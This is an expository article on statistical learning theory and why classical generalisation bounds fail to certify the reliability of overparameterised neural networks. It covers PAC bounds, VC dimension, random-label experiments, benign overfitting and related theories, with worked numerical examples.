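# Learning-theoretic guarantees for the reliability of neural networks

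## What a bound from learning theory promises

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule inferred from examples will also work on new cases. Its best-known results are generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is an upper limit, computed from the training data, on how often a trained model will err on new data. The limit holds with a stated probability. For a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, such a limit would amount to a mathematical guarantee of reliability. But for networks of ordinary size, the classical bounds are too large to be informative. The philosophers of science Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in their survey *Reliability in Machine Learning*, count the mismatch between this theory and the practical success of neural networks among the deepest theoretical problems in the field.

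### The learning problem

*Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, a set of lecture slides by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, uses the example of a pedestrian detector for a self-driving vehicle. The developer has a training set of n camera images, each labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The theory assumes that every pair of image and label is an independent random draw from one probability distribution, D, and that the images the vehicle later encounters will come from the same D. Nobody knows D. The developer has only the training set and a procedure that turns it into a model h.

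A loss function scores each answer. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the n training examples is the training error, Rₙ(h). The average loss over D is the population risk, R(h), which under zero-one loss is the probability that h errs on the next draw. The generalisation gap is R(h) − Rₙ(h). A developer can compute the training error exactly, but can only estimate or bound the population risk.

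Training error and population risk can differ greatly. The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a learner who must predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, when half of all papayas are tasty. One possible model stores the label of every papaya in the sample and predicts "not tasty" for any other. It has zero training error, but its population risk is one half, the same as a coin flip, because a new papaya practically never matches a stored one exactly.

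### The PAC guarantee

Some condition has to rule such models out, and first somebody had to define success. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, supplied the definition that computer scientists still use, under the later name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it as follows. A class H of models is PAC learnable if there are a training procedure and a function m(ε, δ) with this property: for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution D on which some member of H makes no errors, a sample of at least m(ε, δ) independent draws from D leads the procedure to a model h such that

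P( R(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The accuracy parameter ε is the share of new images on which the model may err. The confidence parameter δ is the share of possible training sets from which the procedure may produce a model with error above ε. Neither can be zero. The confidence parameter must allow for a sample that, by bad luck, consists of the same image over and over, and the accuracy parameter must allow for the fine details of D that even a representative sample misses.

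Valiant's definition used a single parameter for both the error and the probability of failure, though he remarked that two would be more precise. He illustrated it with an urn containing marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Drawing 200 × (S + ln 100) marbles, or about 2,900 for ten types, is enough to see representatives of all but 1 percent of the marbles with probability above 99 percent. So a good sample may still miss types that make up 1 percent of the urn, and 1 percent of samples may miss more than that.

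The probability δ applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Afterwards, as Grote and colleagues stress, an unrepresentative sample may already have misled the developer. Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe the user as betting that the one sample in hand is not among the problematic fraction δ. A finished network's population risk is a fixed number that either lies under the bound or does not, so a bound at 95 percent confidence does not give that particular network a 95 percent chance of being good.

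The condition that some model in H makes no errors is often unrealistic. The "agnostic" version of the definition drops it and requires only that the procedure find a model whose error rate is within ε of the best in H, however poor that is. If the best available detector errs on 30 percent of images, an agnostic learner succeeds by finding one that errs on at most 30 percent plus ε. Valiant also required the procedure to run in a feasible amount of time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat that requirement separately, since how much data is needed and how much computing is needed are different questions.

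### From one model to many

The arithmetic behind most bounds starts from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose that somebody picks a model h before seeing the data. Its errors on the n examples then behave like n independent tosses of a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h), and the training error is the observed share of "wrong". The one-sided form of the inequality, in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, yields for any t > 0

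P( R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a permitted gap of √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 0.0055, or about half a percentage point. (Bounding the gap in both directions replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which makes little difference.) The result does not depend on the size or inner structure of h.

This argument fails when the same data are used to choose h. Because all the examples helped select the model, whether it errs on one depends on the others, and its errors can no longer be treated as independent coin tosses. In the extreme case of the papaya memoriser, all n recorded errors are zero by construction, so their average is no evidence of its population risk.

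Lecture slides from Georgia Tech illustrate this with coins. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads every time. With 1,000 fair coins, each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is about 62 percent. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a coin chosen before the tosses, so it does not justify picking out that coin afterwards and reporting its record as evidence of bias. A training procedure that searches many models for the one with the fewest errors also makes its choice after seeing the results.

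The classical remedy is to pay for the search in advance. Let H be a finite class of |H| models, which the developer settles on before seeing the data. Each model has its own set of misleading samples, on which its training error falls short of its population risk by t or more, and each such set has probability at most exp(−2nt²). The probability that the actual sample misleads about at least one model cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, a step that mathematicians call the union bound:

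P( some h in H has R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≥ t ) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ again and solving for t gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The inequality holds for all members of the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns, however often the developer looks at the data while choosing. The gap depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so adding models widens it slowly at first. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, going from one model to a million raises the permitted gap from 0.55 to 1.3 percentage points.

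### Counting behaviours instead of models

The union bound adds up the misleading samples of different models as if they never overlapped. Two detectors that differ in the last digit of one weight give the same answer on almost every image, so nearly the same samples mislead about both, but the bound counts those samples twice. For an infinite class, the formula gives no limit at all. This includes the class of all rules of the form "answer yes if x is below a", where a is any real number, although it seems that such simple rules should have a limit.

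Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, improved on counting the members of a class by using its growth function, m(r), which is the largest number of different ways the members can label r points. For the threshold rules, m(r) is r + 1, since only the position of the cut among the points matters. Their proof replaces the unknown population risk with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n points. The class can label the combined 2n points in at most m(2n) ways, however many members it has, so a union bound over these labellings is enough. For n ≥ 2/t², the probability that some member's training error and population risk differ by more than t is at most 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nt²/8).

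Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that there are only two kinds of growth function. Either m(r) equals 2ʳ for every r, so that the class can produce every labelling of some set of r points, however large r is, or m(r) grows no faster than a fixed power of r. In the second case the exponential factor in the bound shrinks faster than m(r) grows, so the bound falls towards zero as data accumulate. The second case holds when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for thresholds and 4 for upright rectangles in the plane. It is 2 for intervals on a line, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. A finite class has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|, since labelling d points in every way takes 2ᵈ different models.

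A class has the uniform convergence property if, for a large enough sample, training error is close to population risk for all models in the class simultaneously, with high probability and under any distribution. For problems with two labels, this property, PAC learnability and finite VC dimension are equivalent. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) proved the equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. For a class of VC dimension d, uniform convergence bounds the gap between training error and population risk by √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ), up to a constant factor, so d replaces ln|H|. No proof can improve this bound by more than a constant factor if it must hold for every distribution and every member of the class.

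A more general guarantee can require many more examples, even in small problems. Blumer and colleagues analyse a learner that draws the smallest upright rectangle around the positive examples. Their direct argument shows that 176 examples are enough for an error of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. Their general theorem, with VC dimension d = 4, requires 2,248. The theorem covers any procedure that returns a rectangle consistent with the data, but this extra coverage doesn't help a user who runs only the smallest-rectangle learner.

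### A network with 10 million weights

Now take a network with 10 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. A developer trains it on 50,000 labelled images until it labels all of them correctly, and holds back another 10,000 images. The network's design and number format are fixed before training, so H can be the class of all networks with that design and format. For models with real-valued parameters, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend counting the models that can be stored as a rough guide, but they warn that the answer depends on how the machine stores numbers.

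The weights occupy 320 million bits, so |H| is at most 2 to the power of 320 million, and ln|H| is about 222 million. The confidence term, ln(1/0.05), adds 3. Dividing the sum by 2n = 100,000 gives about 2,218, and the square root of that is 47. The bound therefore limits population risk to at most 0 + 47, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels and 0.9 for ten. A vacuous bound is still true, but it is not evidence that the network is bad, because an excellent network and a useless one with the same training error would have the same bound. To reduce the permitted gap to 0.1, the developer would need about 11 billion images. With only 50,000 images, the developer would have to shrink the class to about 1,400 bits, enough for fewer than 45 weights.

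The perfect fit changes the formula but does not improve the bound here. A model whose risk exceeds ε labels all n examples correctly with probability at most exp(−εn), and the union bound then gives a risk of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, with no square root. This bound is smaller than the one with the square root only when its value is below one half, and here its value is about 4,400.

Using the VC dimension does not fix the calculation either. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed that for networks with W weights in L layers, built from piecewise linear units such as ReLU, the VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL·log(W/L) and WL·log W. For 10 million weights in ten layers, the first expression exceeds a billion. Their theorem assumes weights of unlimited precision, and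 storing each weight in 32 bits caps the VC dimension at 320 million, but both numbers are far larger than 50,000.

This network is both overparameterised and interpolating. It is overparameterised because it has enough capacity, relative to the data, that many very different settings of its weights fit the training set. It is interpolating because the trained model fits its training data exactly, including any wrong labels. The two properties are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A single threshold on a line that separates 50,000 points without error is interpolating but not overparameterised, because all the thresholds that achieve this lie in one narrow gap between two neighbouring points. A polynomial of degree 20 fitted to ten points is overparameterised, because infinitely many such polynomials pass through all ten. If the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients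 heavily, however, it will return a smooth curve that misses most of the points and so does not interpolate.

Capacity depends on more than the number of parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rules built from sin(θx) that has infinite VC dimension, even though θ is its only adjustable number. By raising the frequency, a learner can make the wave match any labels on suitably placed points. Conversely, training a network with millions of weights may reach only a small and well-behaved part of what the weights could express, and this possibility gives hope of better bounds.

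### What a tight bound would leave out

Suppose someone proved, at 95 percent confidence, that the pedestrian detector's population risk is at most 2 percent. A user who asked for a "reliable" detector might still be disappointed, because population risk is an average. If night scenes make up 2 percent of D, the detector could fail on all of them and still satisfy the bound, which therefore doesn't protect a person crossing the road at night. The bound also doesn't identify which answers to distrust.

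An attacker does not draw images from D. Grote and colleagues describe changes to an input that no human would notice but that cause grave errors. Such images may have almost no probability under D, so a detector could fail on all of them with hardly any increase in its population risk. Conditions also change without an attacker. For example, as the COVID-19 virus mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A model's accuracy can depend on something that holds only where its data came from. Grote and colleagues mention models that classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. Relying on those annotations would improve a model's bound for the original hospital.

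For some uses, 2 percent is much too coarse, and so is a far smaller figure. A detector that handles ten images a second and errs on one in 10,000 makes three or four errors an hour. Some errors matter more than others, but zero-one loss scores a missed pedestrian and a false alarm alike. A developer can weight the loss, since the theory covers any loss with a limited range, but the permitted gap grows in proportion to that range. Counting a missed pedestrian as 100 and a false alarm as 1 makes the gap a hundred times larger. Some goals cannot be scored this way at all. Where a model advises doctors, the aim is better treatment, and Grote and colleagues argue that the usual accuracy tests cannot establish this and that randomised clinical trials would be the ideal test.

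### Five questions for a certificate

A certificate is a guarantee that can be computed for a particular model and is valid under stated assumptions. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) compares frameworks for producing certificates by whether the bound is computable, whether it is non-vacuous, whether it restricts the kind of model and whether it needs data beyond the training set. Most proposals can be classified using five similar questions.

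Many bounds cannot be computed because they contain a constant that nobody has worked out or a property of D that nobody can observe. The VC bound, as usually stated, has an unspecified constant in front, so it shows how the gap shrinks with more data but does not give a number for any one network. The finite-class bound can be computed because it needs only a count of bits.

A bound can be invalid even when its theorem is correct, because the theorem can be misapplied. The user has to choose the hypothesis class before seeing the data, and the confidence has to cover everything the user tried. Someone who computes 20 bounds, each at 95 percent confidence, and reports the smallest no longer has 95 percent confidence in it. Setting δ to 0.0025 instead of 0.05 for each bound restores 95 percent confidence, by the same union argument as before.

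A bound may not apply to the deployed model. Bazinet and colleagues observe that most bounds for medium-sized and large networks either are vacuous or apply only to a modified version of the network. A guarantee for the modified version may be scientifically interesting, but it transfers to the original only if someone also bounds how often the two disagree.

Bounds from learning theory typically assume that examples are independent and that their distribution is the same in training and in use. Gerchinovitz and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and add that no meaningful guarantee from a finite sample can do without assumptions of some kind. Independence fails more often than it may appear to. For many purposes, 50,000 video frames from ten drives are closer to ten independent examples than to 50,000.

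*How tight is it?* At a minimum, a bound should be lower than the error rate of random guessing. A more demanding standard is the network's error on images not used in training, such as the 10,000 held back here. If the network errs on 5 percent of those, a bound of 60 percent is non-vacuous for ten labels but of little use to anyone deciding whether to deploy the network. The finite-class bound does well on the first four questions, provided that the images are independent draws from the distribution the network will face. It does badly on this one, because its value is 47 and would still be 47 if δ contributed nothing.

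## Why networks that fit their training data exactly defeat the classical bounds

The bound of 47 for the example network might be improved if training reaches only a small class of the models that the network's weights could express. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea by training networks on data from which there was nothing to learn.

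### Networks that fit random labels

In "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (2017), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random category and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Random labels have no relation to the photographs, so a model trained on them can do no better than guessing on new photographs, which gives an error of 90 percent. The results below are for training without regularisation, meaning changes to training that favour simpler models.

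| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

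Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95 percent of the random labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore learn from correct labels while memorising wrong ones.

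Regularisation does not account for the good results on true labels. Inception's test error was 11 percent with random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 14 percent without either. Most of the networks could also fit random labels with the weight penalty on, though AlexNet could not.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results imply that the models training can reach do not form a simple class in the classical sense. If they did, the generalisation gap would be small for all of them under any distribution, including one with random labels. Every model has a population risk of 90 percent under random labels, so the training error would also have to be near 90 percent, but it was near zero. The same training procedure nevertheless generalises well from true labels.

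The same reasoning applies to more refined measures than the number of weights. Rademacher complexity, a standard one, measures how well the best model in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1, on average. If the class can match all such labels perfectly, this measure takes its largest value, 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce every labelling of n inputs, each made up of d numbers. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, a hundredth as many as the example network has.

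The argument depends on the words "under any distribution". Bartlett and Long point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) that Zhang and colleagues considered a class of models that doesn't depend on the data. A bound can avoid the argument if its value depends on the trained model, for instance on the size of its weights. Such a bound could be small for the network trained on true labels and large for the one trained on random labels.

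### Complexity measures that rank networks backwards

Researchers proposed many bounds of this kind, each with its own measure of a trained network's complexity. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three options each. They stopped training each network at about the same small training loss. Repeat runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

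The study checked, for each pair of networks, whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger generalisation gap. Its score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for a reversed one.

The number of weights scored −0.175, because bigger networks tended to have smaller gaps. A well-known bound that multiplies the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch an input) scored −0.537, which means it put about three pairs in four in the wrong order. The best measures concerned sharpness, or how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit to the training data. One that scaled the changes to the size of each weight scored 0.484, so it ordered about three pairs in four correctly.

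A moderate score can still mislead, because Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure reflecting only a network's depth would score 0.362. They therefore also computed scores among networks that differed in a single setting and averaged these over the seven settings. On this average, the depth-only measure scored 0.11, the sharpness measure 0.516 and the spectral bound −0.434.

A bound with a negative score can still be valid, since an upper limit can hold for every network and still rank them backwards. But a negative score does suggest that the quantity the bound mainly depends on isn't what makes networks generalise. A measure with a positive score, such as sharpness, can help a developer choose between two networks, but the ranking doesn't limit either network's error. These rankings also come from one family of networks on two image datasets.

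Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, also found that bounds based on weight norms can grow with more training data even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, so doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60 percent. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values as the data increased. The problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

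### A good classifier with a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the fault lay in uniform convergence itself, and they built a case simple enough to prove it. Each input has a short part x₁ and a long part x₂. The short part carries the label: x₁ = 2yu, where y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The long part is noise, consisting of D independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. The model answers with the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and one pass of gradient descent over the n examples gives

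w₁ = 2nu,  w₂ = the sum of yᵢx₂⁽ⁱ⁾ over all n examples.

On a new input, the short part contributes 4y to the output, which has the right sign. The long part contributes noise with mean zero and standard deviation about 32√(n/D). If D is about a thousand times n, this standard deviation is about 1, and the noise reverses the output's sign on fewer than one input in 10,000. Gradient descent therefore generalises very well here. On a training input, the long part contributes about 32y more, because w₂ contains that input's own noise. The output is about 36y, and the training error is zero.

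If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the model gets every reversed example wrong. Yet Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the real one.

This defeats any two-sided uniform bound, which limits the difference between population risk and sample error in both directions. Such a bound may ignore a fraction δ of possible samples, but on the rest it must hold for all models in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter allow the smallest useful class, which contains only the models that gradient descent produces from the remaining samples. Separating every sample from its reversal would require discarding at least one of each pair, or about half of all samples, but δ is at most a quarter. So some sample S remains together with its reversal S′. Every model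 in the class has a population risk below some tiny ε, but the model trained on S has an error of 1 on S′, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point and ran between the spheres elsewhere. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training data.

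The result does not cover training with explicit regularisation, and it concerns two-sided bounds. Bartlett and Long object that these bounds fail because a good model has high error on an unlucky sample, which is harmless. A guarantee of good performance requires only that bad models rarely have low error on their training data. However, Nagarajan and Kolter had already shown that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction only, are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

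### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler model

Setting w₂ to zero in the linear example gives a model with few weights and a tight bound. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this and answered that a bound on the modified model would not fully explain why the original generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, argue that it can supply part of the explanation. They introduce a surrogate Q, a simpler model tied to the learned model h, and split the average generalisation gap into three terms:

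E[R(h) − Rₙ(h)] = E[R(h) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − Rₙ(Q)] + E[Rₙ(Q) − Rₙ(h)].

We need uniform convergence only to bound the middle term, the surrogate's generalization gap. The outer terms are the differences between the two models in population risk and in training error, and other arguments can bound them.

In one of their examples, inputs are strings of 2d random bits and the label depends on whether more than half the bits are 1. The learner is correct except on inputs that are not in the training set but whose complement, the string with every bit flipped, is. With n training inputs, its population risk is at most n/2²ᵈ, which is negligible for long strings. But it misclassifies the complement of nearly every training input, so two-sided uniform convergence gives a bound near 1, for the same reason as before. The surrogate drops the first k bits of each training input and averages over their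 possible values. This leaves the average population risk unchanged and makes an error on a complement unlikely. With 50,000 strings of 100 bits, their formula bounds the average gap at about 2 percent if the surrogate drops 25 bits, and at less than 0.1 percent if it drops 30.

The method needs a well-chosen surrogate. If Q discards nothing or everything, the equation still holds but reduces to the gap being equal to itself. Averaging over the discarded bits also requires knowing their distribution, which is easy for random strings, but nobody knows it for photographs.

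### Why label noise makes bounds loose

Bartlett and Long study what can guarantee good accuracy in least-norm linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. There are more weights than examples, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the procedure picks the smallest. Excess risk is the model's average squared error minus that of the best possible predictor.

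The theorem covers any bound on excess risk, however it was derived, that depends only on the learned model, the sample size n and the confidence parameter δ. The bound must also be valid for a broad family of distributions and not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. For every such bound, there are ordinary-looking distributions on which the true excess risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

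The proof compares a benign setting with a bad one. In the benign setting, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a new input never repeats a training input. In the bad setting, there are only 2n possible inputs, and the sample contains about half of them, some more than once. When an input repeats, the least-norm model fits the average of its labels. Bartlett and Long choose the label noise in the benign setting to match this averaging, so that the learned model and the number of distinct training inputs have the same joint distribution in both settings.

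In the bad world, about 35 percent of the possible inputs appear in the sample exactly once. The model repeats the one noisy label it saw for each of these inputs. If such an input comes up again with fresh noise, the model's expected squared error is twice the noise variance, while the best predictor's is the noise variance itself. The model's excess risk is therefore at least about a third of the noise variance, however large n is, and a valid bound must be at least that large. Since the bound depends only on the model and the sample size, it must usually be about as large in the benign world, where the model is good. The argument requires label noise, because without it the memorised labels would be correct.

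The theorem does not rule out bounds that use the sample itself, which could detect the repeated inputs, or bounds computed from fresh data. Later work proves the broader result that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models.

### Benign overfitting

An explanation of why a model generalises can use facts that no user could know, such as the true distribution or the noise-free labels, and it can hold only on average or only as the sample grows without limit. A certificate has to give a number that the user can compute for one model from one finite sample. A test on 10,000 held-out images can certify the example network without explaining why it generalises. The best-developed theories of interpolation are explanations rather than certificates.

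Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a least-norm model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on the covariance of the inputs, and specifically on its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, which give the variance of the inputs along different directions. They define two "effective ranks" of the directions after the first k:

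r_k = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …) / μₖ₊₁,

R_k = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)² / (μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …).

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The noise then adds to the excess risk an amount of order

σ² · ( k*/n + n/R_k* ),

where σ² is the noise variance. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all tend to zero. In other words, there must be few important directions and far more unimportant ones than examples, with a total variance that is small compared with n. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives the intuition that many roughly equal small eigenvalues spread the cost of overfitting over many directions. Each then absorbs a little noise and has little effect on new predictions.

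For example, with 50,000 examples, 100 directions with variance 1 and 10 million with variance 0.0001, r₀/n is 0.022, k* is 100, and the noise term is about 0.7 percent of σ², up to constants that the theorem does not specify. If instead each eigenvalue were half the one before, r_k would be 2 for every k and never reach the threshold, so the error from fitting the noise would not vanish as the number of examples grew.

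A user cannot check the condition for benign overfitting from the data. Bartlett and Long note that when overfitting is benign, the sample eigenvalues are a very poor estimate of the true ones, because all but the largest few sample eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) later derived benign overfitting from a form of uniform convergence restricted to exact fits with small weights, which weakens the case against uniform convergence as an explanation. But the resulting bound depends on the noise level and the size of the true coefficients, which the user doesn't know, and it is proved for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

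### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory covers Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the data. In classical statistics, the complexity penalty for a model with d parameters and n training examples is (d/2)·ln n. Watanabe proved that the penalty for a singular model is λ·ln n to leading order, where the learning coefficient λ can be much smaller than d/2.

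The coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the tolerance ε for extra loss shrinks. That volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, sometimes with a logarithmic factor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss a²b² on a square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. This loss has a coefficient of ½, and about 5.6 percent of the square is nearly optimal at a tolerance of 0.0001 because the loss is zero along both axes. The ordinary loss a² + b² has a single best point and a coefficient of 1, and 0.008 percent of the square is nearly optimal at the same tolerance.

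Bayesian generalisation error is measured here as the divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones. For large n, its expected value is about λ/n. With 50,000 examples, a λ of 1,000 would give an error of 0.02, while using d/2 for the example network in place of λ would give 100. So the theory can explain why the number of weights overstates a network's complexity. Researchers can also estimate a local version of λ around one trained network.

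But this estimate is not a certificate, because the formula is asymptotic and gives no confidence level for a fixed n, and λ depends on the unknown true distribution. The formula also describes a Bayesian average, whereas gradient descent returns a single network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) says it is unknown whether the link with generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting, and *Math for AI safety* lists as an open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

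### Does older theory already explain it?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that interpolation does not require a new theory. According to Wilson, a learner can use a very flexible class of models and still generalise if it has a "soft" preference for simple models that fit the data. On this view, long-established PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds describe how neural networks behave.

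A countable-hypothesis bound is a small change to the finite-class bound. Before seeing the data, the user gives every model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and divides the failure probability δ among the models in proportion. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Simple models get large weights P(h) and therefore small penalties. If P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length in bits of h's description in a code chosen beforehand, the bound depends on the length of the trained network's description in that code.

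In the random-label experiment, a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories must typically contain at least 166,000 bits of information about them, so its description-length bound exceeds 1. A network of the same class trained on true labels might have a much shorter description and therefore a useful bound. Because the bound has a different value for each model, the inference from Zhang and colleagues' results does not apply to it.

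Label noise is harder to accommodate. Suppose we replace one label in ten with a random category. Recording the noisy labels would take about 0.72 bits per example, even for someone who knew all the true ones. A network that fits the noisy labels exactly must typically contain that information, which keeps the bound at about 0.5 or above however many examples there are, although an excellent predictor would err on only 9 percent of new noisy labels. Wilson's argument is therefore better at explaining why networks can generalise than at providing tight guarantees for networks that have memorised errors. Compression bounds address how short a description real networks allow.

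### Universal induction and learning dynamics

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, ask where the preference for simple models should come from. A soft preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem, and data alone cannot provide one. They consider functions that map whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. After observing f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, most people would guess that f(0) = 0. But the functions that fit these observations are split equally among all 19 possible values of f(0). Past problems cannot provide the preference either, because generalising from them to the next problem also requires one.

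Their answer builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They measure length relative to the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can outperform this ideal only to the extent that it already contains additional information about the data. The result gives a reason for favouring some models over others, a choice that classical bounds leave to the user. However, it does not provide a certificate, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction and the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

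In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) track how each step of gradient descent changes the network's outputs on the training examples. They divide the possible directions of change into a "signal channel", along which training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", along which it does not. They prove that errors in the reservoir cannot influence predictions on new inputs. Within the signal channel, real patterns push the weights the same way at every step, so their effect grows in proportion to training time. Random fluctuations between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time. Label noise that enters the signal channel can still harm predictions.

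The theory also yields a training rule that needs no validation data. It updates a weight only if the square of its average gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds the variance of the gradient divided by b − 1. The rule uses each example to test what the others in the batch suggest, which on average over fresh batches correctly estimates how fast a training step reduces population risk. However, this estimate does not bound the error that remains, and it has no confidence level. The theory's account of test error also separates the true labels from their noise, which a developer with 50,000 labelled images cannot do.

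## Whether good performance can be certified from training data alone

Bartlett and Long's theorem does not cover bounds that use the training examples as well as the learned model. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that if the training set is too small for the class of models, no such bound can stay close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

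### Tight bounds and estimators

Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if the difference between the bound and the population risk is small for all algorithms and all distributions. Such a bound is also a good estimate of the population risk, so they study what an estimator can achieve. An estimator E is any rule that takes the training set S and the learned model h and returns a number. A class of models is estimable from n examples, with accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, if some estimator satisfies

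P( |E(S, h) − R(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every algorithm and every distribution under consideration. The probability is over the draw of S.

Estimators and tight bounds are interchangeable. Adding ε to an estimate that is accurate to within ε gives an upper bound that is at most 2ε too high, with the same confidence. For example, an estimator accurate to two percentage points yields a bound at most four points above the truth. Conversely, if every estimator fails, every bound must sometimes be wrong or loose, regardless of the mathematics behind it or the amount of computing it uses.

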